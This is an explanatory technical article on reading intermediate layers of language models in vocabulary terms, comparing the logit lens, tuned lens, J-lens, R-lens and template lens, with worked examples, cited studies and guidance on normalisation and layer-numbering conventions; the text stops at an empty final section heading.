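# Reading intermediate layers of a language model in vocabulary terms: what logit-lens readouts mean and how to report them

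## What a vocabulary readout of an intermediate layer is

A large language model passes text through a stack of layers and, after the last one, computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. A higher score means the word is more likely to come next. A vocabulary readout is the result of applying this scoring step to the model's internal state after an intermediate layer. It also has one score per word, and researchers usually look only at the few highest-scoring words. They use these lists to follow how a prediction develops from layer to layer and to look for things the model computes but doesn't output.

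Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer 8, the model must work out that the animal is a spider, an intermediate concept named in neither the prompt nor the answer. A readout halfway through the model may rank "spider" near the top. How strongly this suggests that the model has just identified the animal depends on what the scoring step does to a vector from the middle of the model.

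### From tokens to a prediction

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token in the text, a transformer looks up a vector called the token's embedding, which in the largest GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers.

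A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small neural network that transforms what is already at the position. Both blocks add their results to the vector. After any layer, the residual stream therefore equals the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

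Three operations turn the last residual-stream vector into a prediction. The final normalisation (LayerNorm or RMSNorm, depending on the model) brings the vector to a standard scale. The unembedding matrix W_U, a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token, then multiplies the vector to give each token a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to 1.

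At each position, the model predicts the next token. At the word "is" in the spider prompt, the vector starts out encoding little more than the word "is", and the layers add to it until it encodes a prediction of the next token.

### The logit lens

A lens is a fixed map from an intermediate residual-stream vector to scores over the vocabulary. The oldest and simplest is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist (2020), introduced in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer unchanged. If h is the residual-stream vector at some layer and position, the readout, as probabilities, is

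softmax(W_U norm(h))

At the last layer, the vocabulary readout is the model's output. At earlier layers, it needs no training or labelled examples. *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024) contrasts it with probing, where a researcher trains a separate classifier for each layer and must choose beforehand which labels it should detect.

The sum of layer outputs makes plain what the lens leaves out. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers. Let h_12 be the residual-stream vector after layer 12, and let u_13 be what layer 13 adds to it, u_14 what layer 14 adds, and so on. The model's real logits are

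W_U norm(h_12 + u_13 + u_14 + … + u_48)

and the logit lens at layer 12 gives

W_U norm(h_12)

The second line is the first with every later layer's contribution set to zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) defines the method this way. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the resulting scores "pseudo-logits". They are what the model would predict if no later layer added anything.

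In a real run, the later layers also contribute to the output, and their contribution depends on h_12. A word with a middling score at layer 12 may rank first in the final output because later layers raise its score, and a word at the top at layer 12 may no longer rank near the top.

Replacing the missing terms with zero is also debatable. Suppose layers 13 to 48 add roughly the same vector in every text, plus a part that depends on the text. In the model, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix then always operate on vectors that include the constant part, but the lens applies them to a vector without it. Belrose and colleagues therefore call the choice of zero "somewhat arbitrary". Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer from data, and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) of Gurnee and colleagues replaces the zero with an average effect of the later layers.

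### What a column of readouts looks like

Readouts come in a grid, with layers along one side and token positions along the other; one combination of the two is a cell. A column shows every layer at a single position. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, gives a column for gemma-3-4b-pt, an open-weight Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The column covers layers 15 to 30 and lists the eight highest-scoring tokens at each. These are the ones that the explainer picks out:

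| Layers | Tokens among the top eight |
|---|---|
| Lower layers of the column | been, not, a |
| After layer 26 | spider, legs |
| Layer 29 | eight |

The words at the bottom could continue almost any sentence ending in "has". "Eight" suits this sentence in particular. "Spider" names the animal the sentence describes, but it makes no sense as the next word ("the animal that spins webs has spider"), even though the lens computes its score in the same way as the others.

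### The 2020 observations on GPT-2

nostalgebraist tried the lens on a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3, and plotted the resulting grid in several ways. One plot printed the top token in each cell. Another gave the rank, at each layer, of the token that the model would finally put first, where rank is a token's place when one sorts the vocabulary by score and 1 is the highest. A further plot showed the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

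The readouts generally began as nonsense in some of the earliest layers, became rough guesses with the right part of speech or register, and then improved, though at some positions one of these phases was missing. After "model with 175", the intermediate layers gave "million", the model's final prediction was a comma, and the actual text had "billion". After "an aut", the intermediate layers first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". By the middle layers, the model's final top prediction was usually already among the leading candidates, even where their order was still wrong.

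In GPT-2, the resemblance to the input token seemed to vanish after the first layer. This surprised nostalgebraist, since one might expect the layers to shift gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output. Readers of the post pointed out that KL divergence is not symmetric and that the plots had measured it only from the output. When nostalgebraist also measured it from the input, the change after the first layer was much smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000.

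The progression from nonsense to a rough guess to a better guess was observed in GPT-2, and other models behave differently. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token is often the input token itself in more than half the layers. In 2021, nostalgebraist reported that the plain logit lens fails to extract useful information from the GPT-Neo family. A researcher therefore has to establish the progression separately for any other model.

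Logit-lens readouts of intermediate layers need not make sense. nostalgebraist imagined a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors arbitrarily at each layer. This model would hold the same information and produce the same output, but applying the unembedding matrix to its intermediate layers would give gibberish. The post suggests two reasons why real models do not rotate their vectors this way.

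Intermediate layers can be read in vocabulary terms partly because of residual connections. Each layer adds a change to its input, so it doesn't have to learn to preserve the vector, and the layers tend to keep the same coordinate system unless something causes them to change it. Another reason is weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large change. If a single layer needs a weight of 1 to make a change, the penalty is 1. If ten layers each make a tenth of that change with a weight of 0.1, the total penalty is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. The prediction then forms gradually, so the intermediate vectors already somewhat resemble the final one.

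This explanation is plausible, but the post does not test it, and nostalgebraist noted that it is hard to reconcile with the sudden loss of the input. Later measurements also limit how far the first reason holds. In Pythia 12B, an open model, Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the residual stream differ more between layers that are farther apart, often with a sharp change at the final layer. The coordinates that neighbouring layers share may therefore differ from those the unembedding matrix uses.

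The original post cautions that the activations presumably hold other information that scores over tokens cannot convey, and that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

### Three meanings a reader may give to a readout

Someone who finds "spider" in a column may take it as a sign that the model is moving towards predicting the word "spider", that the vector contains the concept of a spider, or that the model is using that concept to work out the number of legs. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

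A vocabulary readout can be interpreted as a forecast of the model's output. The formula supports this interpretation most directly, since the lens reuses the steps that produce the output. The evidence for it is agreement with the real output over many texts, but the logit lens often agrees poorly. Belrose and colleagues tested a variant that keeps the model's last layer on GPT-Neo-2.7B. They averaged the lens's predictions over a large body of text and compared them with the average of the model's actual predictions. At most layers the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, because the lens consistently favours certain tokens. For comparison, the same measure gives a difference of only 0.0068 bits between Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model of the same family about 75 times its size.

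Because of that bias, part of the apparent change between layers comes from the lens, which undermines the common description of such plots as a model changing its mind. A rational forecaster's estimates should not move in a direction that an onlooker can predict, because the forecaster could have made the adjustment already. Logit-lens readouts do move predictably, away from the tokens that the lens favours.

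A readout can be interpreted as **a list of the layer's contents**, in which "spider" can appear whether or not the model is about to write it. This interpretation needs evidence that the word appears in the readout when the concept is present and doesn't when the concept is absent. In the spider prompt, the word "webs" might bring up "spider" by association, so a fair comparison would include sentences that mention webs but don't call for an animal.

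Even a well-controlled inventory is incomplete. A token's logit depends on how well the normalised vector lines up with that token's row in W_U, and information in other directions either doesn't appear in the readout or raises the logits of scattered, unrelated words. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, therefore treat the result as an approximation of what the final layer can decode linearly. The readout may miss a large share of the information. With the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that the few vocabulary directions active at a time, typically no more than 25, account for at most 10% of the variance of the residual stream. *J-Space* points out that variance does not measure information, but the figure gives little reason to treat the top ten words as a full list.

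For the same reason, a word's absence from a readout is weak evidence that the model lacks access to it. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a sentence about two senses of "plasma", in which the second half repeats the wording of the first up to the next "plasma". The model predicted the word correctly, but the readouts at that position ranked it low until the very last layers, even though the model could still retrieve it from earlier in the text.

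The strongest claim is that the model computes with the words in a readout, and a readout cannot establish this. Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens as correlational, meaning that the words it returns are at most information that someone could recover from the activation. To find out whether the model uses them, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the answer changes accordingly. On the spider prompt, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's answer went from 8 to 6.

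In one experiment from the same paper, a word in the readouts mattered for some tasks but not others. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that never name the language, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts for all four kinds of task they set. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

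A model can also use information that does not appear in the readout. When continuing a passage with fixed-width lines, the model broke its own lines at roughly the right column, which requires some record of line length, yet the J-lens readouts contained no numbers. Numbers appeared once the researchers asked how long a line was. Swapping these numbers for others changed the model's answer, but the same swap while the model was only continuing the text did not move the line breaks.

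## Choosing a lens for the question asked

Some lenses forecast a model's output well, and others are better at showing what the model works out on the way to it. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all take the same residual-stream vector h, and all finish with the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix. They differ in what they do to h before those two steps. Each has the form

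softmax(W_U norm(M h + c))

where M is a matrix and c is a constant vector. Both can differ from layer to layer.

| Lens | M | c | How to obtain them | What the readout approximates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity matrix | Zero | Nothing to fit | The output if later layers added nothing |
| Tuned lens | Trained matrix A_ℓ | Trained vector b_ℓ | Minimise KL divergence to the model's final output | The model's next-token prediction |
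| J-lens | Average Jacobian J_ℓ | Zero | Average derivatives over about 1,000 prompts | Words that the vector makes the model likelier to say, now or later, across many texts |

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) treats the logit lens as the special case of the J-lens in which the Jacobian is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The Jacobian is the identity at the last layer of every model, so the two lenses give the same readout there.

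### How the tuned lens learns its correction

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens in 2023, after the logit lens worked poorly on BLOOM, OPT 125M and the GPT-Neo family. When they gave GPT-Neo-2.7B the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

The logit lens's bias on that model, measured as a KL divergence, is 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means that the lens's average probability for the tokens the model tends to predict is typically too low by a factor of 16 (2^4) to 32 (2^5). The 0.0068 bits between the two Pythia models correspond to a factor of about 1.005.

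The tuned lens corrects the logit lens in two ways. It adds a constant b_ℓ for what the later layers contribute on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. It also uses a matrix A_ℓ to translate the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer. This translation is needed partly because a few coordinates of the residual stream can vary far more than the rest, and only at some layers. In Pythia 12B, two such coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the layers after it. A readout that depends on them can be wrong wherever their size differs from what the unembedding matrix normally receives.

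Training starts from the identity matrix and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise

KL(model's final distribution ‖ lens's distribution)

averaged over a large body of text. The model itself stays fixed. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65 million tokens in all. The target is the model's prediction and not the word that actually came next, so the lens gains nothing by learning facts about language that the model has not learned.

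"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports that, on the models tested, the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a distribution predicts real text. A trained lens can also work on a related model. When a lens trained on LLaMA 13B was applied to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA by further training, its divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna.

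These results are a good reason to check the logit lens on a model before relying on it. But the models tested date from 2019 to 2023, and the results all measure how well a lens predicts the model's output.

### How the J-lens averages derivatives

The J-lens is not trained to match anything. It rests on the Jacobian, a table of derivatives: the entry in row i and column j gives how much the i-th number of a final-layer vector changes when the j-th number of the intermediate vector changes slightly. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues define

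J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over prompts, over source positions t, and over target positions t′ that are the same as t or later. The readout is then softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Averaging over prompts separates "spider" from "8" in the spider prompt. In that prompt, a small push towards "spider" halfway through the model would mainly raise the score of "8", because the later layers convert the animal into a number of legs. A Jacobian from this prompt alone would associate the spider direction with "8". In most other texts, the same push makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some later point, and the average reflects this general tendency.

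Gurnee and colleagues fitted the lens by running the model on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, similar to the text that models see in pretraining. For each sequence, they ran one backward pass from the final layer for each number in the residual stream, then averaged the results. A model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers therefore needs 4,096 backward passes per sequence, although many can run at once. The text totals 128,000 tokens, about a five-hundredth of what the tuned lens used. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Space* that the prompts need no labels. Ready-made Jacobians for some open models are public.

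The recipe has several variants. Gurnee and colleagues usually took derivatives of the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. They also tried holding the attention pattern fixed, counting only the effect on the current token, and counting only the effect on later tokens. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, these variants gave fairly similar readouts.

In other architectures, the choice of target layer can determine what the lens returns. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the lens to models that pass their vectors through the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, a J-lens aimed at the final state returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. This happened because the effect of a change faded before it reached such a distant target, not because the loops were empty. The paper addressed this by fitting several lenses, each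 aimed at a state that the source layer can still influence. A write-up should therefore name the target layer along with the lens.

### Which lens recovers intermediate concepts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the three lenses on six sets of prompts: multi-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. Each prompt required the model to compute a single-token concept, known in advance, that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The researchers chose one token position per prompt and counted the concept as recovered if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results for different values of k into an area under the curve.

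The J-lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step questions and associations but large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry.

The readouts differ on a multi-step prompt where the model has to identify the planet Mars to reach the answer "red". The J-lens shows "color" in the middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but below layer 58 (on a depth scale from 0 to 100) it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appears in some of its readouts, but ranks lower.

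The comparison is limited because the J-lens's inventors chose the prompts. The score also counts a hit at any layer and doesn't penalize irrelevant words around it, so a lens that tends to list many loosely related words could do well. Still, a lead on six different kinds of task is hard to attribute to one lucky choice of prompts.

### Which lens predicts the output

The lenses rank differently when judged by how well they match the model's next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues compared each lens's output with the model's final output, using KL divergence and how often the top tokens matched. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth. The J-lens was the worst, and through most of the network it had a higher KL divergence than even the uncorrected logit lens.

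Both rankings can be true because the recovery test uses prompts chosen so that the intermediate concept differs from the output. Suppose a model is about to answer "8" with a probability of 0.9, and a lens reads "spider" at a middle layer and gives "8" a probability of 0.01. The lens has found the intermediate concept, but the token "8" alone contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.01), or about 5.8 bits, to the KL divergence. A lens that reads "8" at that layer gets a low divergence but doesn't recover "spider".

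Training pushes the tuned lens towards the second kind of readout. If a feature of an early vector correlates with numerical answers, the training objective rewards the lens for predicting numbers from that feature, whether or not the model has computed the answer yet. In the association and poetry sets, the researchers took the readout at a full stop and at a newline. The next token at such a position carries almost no information about the concept, which helps explain why the tuned lens did so badly on these sets.

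Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's poor agreement with the output as a feature. That is reasonable where the lens also recovers the right concept. But poor agreement alone is not a reason to choose a lens, since one that returned random words would also agree poorly.

### Where in the model the choice matters

The lenses do not differ equally at all depths. Gurnee and colleagues compared them on ordinary text and found four ranges of layers, again with depth from 0 to 100:

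| Depth | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Mostly noise | Mostly noise | Mostly its learned constant |
| About 38–58 | Intermediate concepts | Few intermediate concepts | Likely output |
| About 62–92 | Intermediate concepts | Increasingly close to the J-lens | Likely output |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

Between about layers 38 and 58, the directions that the J-lens and the logit lens assign to the same token become more similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones, rises from near 0 to about 0.7. The two lenses still rarely agree on the top token, because a moderate difference in direction is enough to change which of many thousands of tokens ranks first.

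The researchers call the two middle ranges together the "workspace" because they take the concepts there to be available to many parts of the model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes the lens, a technique, from the internal space that researchers hope it approximates. The distinction matters when choosing a lens because a J-lens readout can be useful to someone who doubts that the model has a workspace, and a failure of the lens on some prompt doesn't show that the workspace is absent.

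For work on the upper layers, the logit lens requires no fitting and gives similar readouts to the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues call it quite useful in practice. A J-lens is most worth fitting for the early part of the middle layers.

### A replication on GPT-2

An informal replication on GPT-2 seems to contradict the J-lens's lead over the logit lens. It compared the ranks the two lenses gave to the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of the small model, the token's median rank was in the thousands under the J-lens but stayed between 1 and 43 under the logit lens.

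The replication measured agreement with the output. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses on this measure, so the result is roughly what they would predict. Because the replication used no prompts with a known intermediate concept, it did not test their main claim.

The replication's second measure, which is harder to dismiss, compared how well the lenses predicted each of the next five tokens at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, a factor of several thousand in probability, even though it averages over future positions. This may be because the average covers all later positions in many different texts. It could therefore favour words that might come up at some point, while the test measures prediction of the exact word at a given place in one text. The result still counts against using the J-lens to predict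 particular future tokens.

The small corpus is a weak explanation for the failure, although the replication first fitted its lens on only 30 sequences and the original work used 1,000. Gurnee and colleagues found that on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens beat the other two on recovery with just 10 prompts. On GPT-2, refitting on 150 sequences made almost no difference.

The choice of positions used in the fit mattered much more. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 1,900, and leaving out 32 improved it to about 400, though the logit lens still did much better. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful gain from leaving out early positions on Sonnet 4.5. A recipe that is robust on one model may need adjusting on another, so it is worth testing a new model's J-lens on a few prompts with known intermediate concepts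 before interpreting its readouts.

GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens. Nostalgebraist developed the method on this model, and Belrose and colleagues likewise found that the simple form works reasonably well on it.

### Four verdicts in Minerva-7B

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tests recovery more closely, using Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained on half Italian and half English text. The researchers gave the model questions that contained a falsehood, such as how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has. In 29 cases, the model answered as if the falsehood were true and the researchers could check for the true answer. For these, they checked whether the true word was among the top ten tokens at any layer between 61% and 94% of the model's depth.

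The true word was there in 25 of the 29 cases with the J-lens and in 21 with the logit lens, at the same layers and positions. The lenses disagreed on four prompts, all in favour of the J-lens. If neither lens were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and all four would favour the same lens with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result doesn't rule out chance.

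The four verdicts also depend on the cut-off. The true words ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and 17th to 21st with the logit lens. At a cut-off of 25, they would count as present with both lenses.

Davide and Collovà repeated the count in other parts of the model:

| Depth | Found with the J-lens | Found with the logit lens | Prompts on which they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 | 10 |
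| 35–61% | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 | 2 |

The J-lens found more in every range, which fits the original comparison. But in the first range, the J-lens found more on six prompts and the logit lens on four, which Davide and Collovà take as a sign of noise. They fitted their J-lens on only 100 sequences and expect a fit on 1,000 to reduce the noise in early layers. The layers where two lenses disagree most are therefore not necessarily those where either is most informative.

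The two lenses worked about equally well for removing the falsehood from the model's activations. For this model and these questions, the choice of lens changed little beyond a few borderline readouts.

### What the average Jacobian approximates

The J-lens has a derivative as its basis, and the tuned lens a statistical fit. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when a lens built from derivatives would also be the best fit. They consider the function f that takes an intermediate vector h to the average of the model's present and future final-layer vectors. The best straight-line approximation to f over many texts, by squared error, has the slope

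W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. A result by the statistician Charles Stein says that if h follows a Gaussian distribution, this slope equals the average Jacobian exactly. The proof uses integration by parts to turn an average of derivatives into an average of f multiplied by the slope of the log density of h. For a Gaussian, that log density is a parabola and its slope a straight line, which leaves just the covariances above.

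A function's average derivative and the slope of its best-fitting line can agree for one distribution of inputs and differ for another. For example, f(x) = x³ has derivative 3x². If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the slope are both 3. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 but the slope is 0.6.

Real residual streams are not Gaussian. In models such as Pythia 12B, for example, a few coordinates have very high variance. The later layers are also not linear, so some error remains whatever slope is chosen. Yan and colleagues measured the errors from both sources in Qwen3-8B, an open model, and found that they shrink as the layer gets closer to the output, which may explain why J-lens readouts are noisy in early layers.

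Even where the J-lens has the right slope, it lacks the intercept of a best-fitting line because its formula contains no constant. It therefore captures little of what the later layers add in every text, which the tuned lens learns as b_ℓ. The missing constant probably contributes to the J-lens's poor agreement with the output. It should matter less when the aim is to see which concept distinguishes one vector from another.

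The effects being averaged also differ greatly between positions, and Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. They refitted the lens using only the 20% of pairs with the strongest effects, then counted the cells in which an intermediate concept was in the top ten. Across the six kinds of task from the original comparison, the average count per prompt rose from 18.7 to 22.1. It didn't rise on multi-step questions, and keeping only the top 1% of pairs lowered the overall average to 16.5. They describe the work as in progress, and all their lenses used only 200 examples.

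The J-lens's averaging favours some concepts over others. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Ostrow and colleagues show that the J-lens preferentially finds directions whose effects grow across the layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tests predictions about these properties on a transformer and on a Bayes filter, a procedure that tracks the hidden state of a random process. If the model uses a concept in opposite ways in different texts, the effects could largely cancel out in the average, and the J-lens could miss the concept even if the model relies on it heavily.

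### The R-lens and concepts longer than one token

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) introduces the R-lens, a successor to the J-lens aimed particularly at early layers. It responds to the concern that errors build up as derivatives pass backwards through many layers. The R-lens keeps the averaging but changes the backward pass, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Some of these rules treat a quantity as fixed, such as the variance that a normalisation step computes, so that its derivative doesn't enter the result. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models, which makes them fairly easy to compare directly.

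Work on a different problem, concepts that need several tokens, provides independent evidence for the R-lens. All the lenses so far score each token separately. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives a prompt whose intermediate concept is "black hole". In Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens lists only "black", at rank 8, which a reader couldn't tell from the start of "black coffee".

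Their method, Concept Lens, takes such first tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete them into phrases. It then gets a vector for each phrase by running it through the model in a fixed sentence, and ranks the phrases by how well their vectors match the original activation. On 2,400 prompts and five models, the right phrase reached the top ten in 54.5% of cases when the method used the R-lens and in 36.6% when it used the J-lens.

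The large gap measures a whole procedure, not just the lens. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the setting. Most failures of the full method therefore occurred because the right phrase never became a candidate. The R-lens may well supply better first tokens, but this comparison doesn't test its readouts on single-token concepts or in early layers.

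The template lens is an alternative for concepts longer than a single token. Gurnee and colleagues built it for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word would appear, and averaged the model's activations at that point. They then subtracted the average for the other words and rescaled the result to account for directions in which activations vary a lot whatever the word. On a transcript about blackmail, the J-lens showed "black" and the template lens showed "blackmail". The template lens can only find words on its list, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it shares some of the tuned lens's faults because it is built from contexts where a word is about to appear.

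### From the question to the lens

| Question | First choice | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How early can one predict the model's output from its internal state? | Tuned lens | The lens may infer an answer that the model has not yet computed |
| Which unstated concept does the model compute on the way? | J-lens | Test the fit on known concepts first |
| What do the upper layers contain, at little cost? | Logit lens | Check that it works on the model at hand |
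| What do the early layers contain? | J-lens and R-lens together | All lenses are unreliable in roughly the first third |
| Is a concept of several tokens present? | Concept Lens or template lens | The candidates limit what can be found |

For the question in the first row, a tuned lens that ranks the right answer first at layer 10 shows that a linear correction can predict the answer from that layer's vector. The model may still need the next twenty layers to compute the answer, so this result doesn't establish when the model "knows" it.

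If a conclusion could depend on the lens, a paper should also report results from a second lens, using the same prompts, layers, positions and cut-off. The second lens should be one that could plausibly give a different result. Agreement in the last few layers adds almost no evidence, because any two lenses will agree there. For an intermediate concept in the middle layers, the logit lens is a good check on the J-lens because it needs no fitting, so faults in the fitting data can't affect it. For a claim about the emerging output, comparison with the tuned lens shows how much of the pattern comes from the logit lens's bias.

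*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, includes a check of this kind. It repeats a supplementary layer-by-layer logit-lens analysis with tuned lenses on the same 100 held-out prompts and plots both sets of curves together. The change of lens made no significant difference to the results. The study calls the check exploratory because it used a single random seed and only some of the layers. If two lenses do disagree, as on the four Minerva prompts, a reader can use the ranks from both to tell whether the concept is missing from one readout or just below the cut-off.

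## Computing the readout correctly

The general formula for a lens, softmax(W_U norm(M h + c)), doesn't specify which vector to take as h or exactly what norm does. Papers make these choices differently, so the same lens on the same model can give different top words. The formula also leaves out the changes some models make to their logits before the softmax.

### The vector and its layer number

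A researcher can read the residual stream at three points in a layer: before the attention block, between the attention and MLP blocks, and after the MLP block. The vector after the MLP block is the same as the vector before attention in the next layer, so most papers use only one of these two.

The middle point helps separate the effects of the two blocks. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used it in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to study why models miscount the letters in a word. They tracked the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention block increased this difference by about 9 percentage points, and its MLP block increased it by about 8. Readouts taken only after each layer would have shown only the combined increase of about 17 points.

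Papers number layers differently. *interpreting GPT* numbers the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 from 0 to 47 and treats the input embedding separately. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) numbers the embedding 0 and the first layer's output 1. "Layer 12" means the vector after thirteen layers in the first scheme and after twelve in the second. Gurnee and colleagues report 25 evenly spaced layers on a depth scale from 0 to 100.

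If a lens has a separate matrix for each layer, a mistake in layer numbering pairs the vector with the wrong matrix. The mistake is hard to notice because the readouts may still look sensible. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy.

Token positions can also confuse readers, because the model's output at each token predicts the next one. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained "crookedly", and took the readout at the fragment "ook". "Orange" ranked first at a range of layers, but the last few layers gave "edly", the rest of the word being copied. A paper should state the token at which it takes each readout, including any chat-formatting token at the end of the prompt.

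### Four conventions for the normalisation

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry), then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, then does the same, and usually adds a learned bias at the end. Published descriptions of the logit lens differ in which of these steps they include.

A two-dimensional residual stream is enough to show the differences. Let h = (7, 1) in a model with RMSNorm. The root mean square is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so dividing h by it gives (1.4, 0.2). Suppose the final normalisation has the learned scale (0.5, 1) and an earlier one has (2, 1). Token A's row in W_U is (1, 0), and token B's is (0, 4).

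| Convention | Logit of A | Logit of B | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full final normalisation | 0.7 | 0.8 | B |
| Normalisation without the learned scale | 1.4 | 0.8 | A |
| An earlier layer's normalisation | 2.8 | 0.8 | A |
| No normalisation | 7 | 4 | A |

Belrose and colleagues define the logit lens with the full final normalisation. This is the safest default because the model applies the same normalisation to the last vector.

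The plots in *interpreting GPT* use vectors taken after layer normalisation "but before the learned point-wise transformation", so they leave out the learned scale and bias. Leaving these out barely changes the order of the tokens if the scale is nearly the same in every coordinate, but in the example it changes which token comes first.

Datta and colleagues apply the normalisation that corresponds to each reading point. If each normalisation has its own learned scale, part of the change between two readouts can come from switching scales. This could especially affect their result for the last MLP block, because it compares a vector before that block with one that goes through the final normalisation.

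TransformerLens, the library they used, may remove this problem. By default, it folds each normalisation's learned scale into the matrix that follows it. The normalisations then have no scales of their own and W_U contains the final one, so the convention gives the same result as the full final normalisation. A paper that uses this library should therefore state whether it kept the default.

In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) studied which languages appear in the intermediate layers of Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, during translation. They give the simplest formula, which just multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix. They write that they follow the 2020 post in using the residual stream "before layer normalization", but the post's note describes vectors taken after normalization.

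The paper's wording could mean either that the code takes the vector before normalisation and then normalises it, a step the formula leaves out, or that the code never normalises it. The difference matters because the paper's results depend on softmax probabilities and a threshold of 0.1, and skipping the division in normalisation changes the probabilities even where it doesn't change the order of the tokens. Anyone relying on the curves should check the code first.

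### Biases, soft caps and scale conventions

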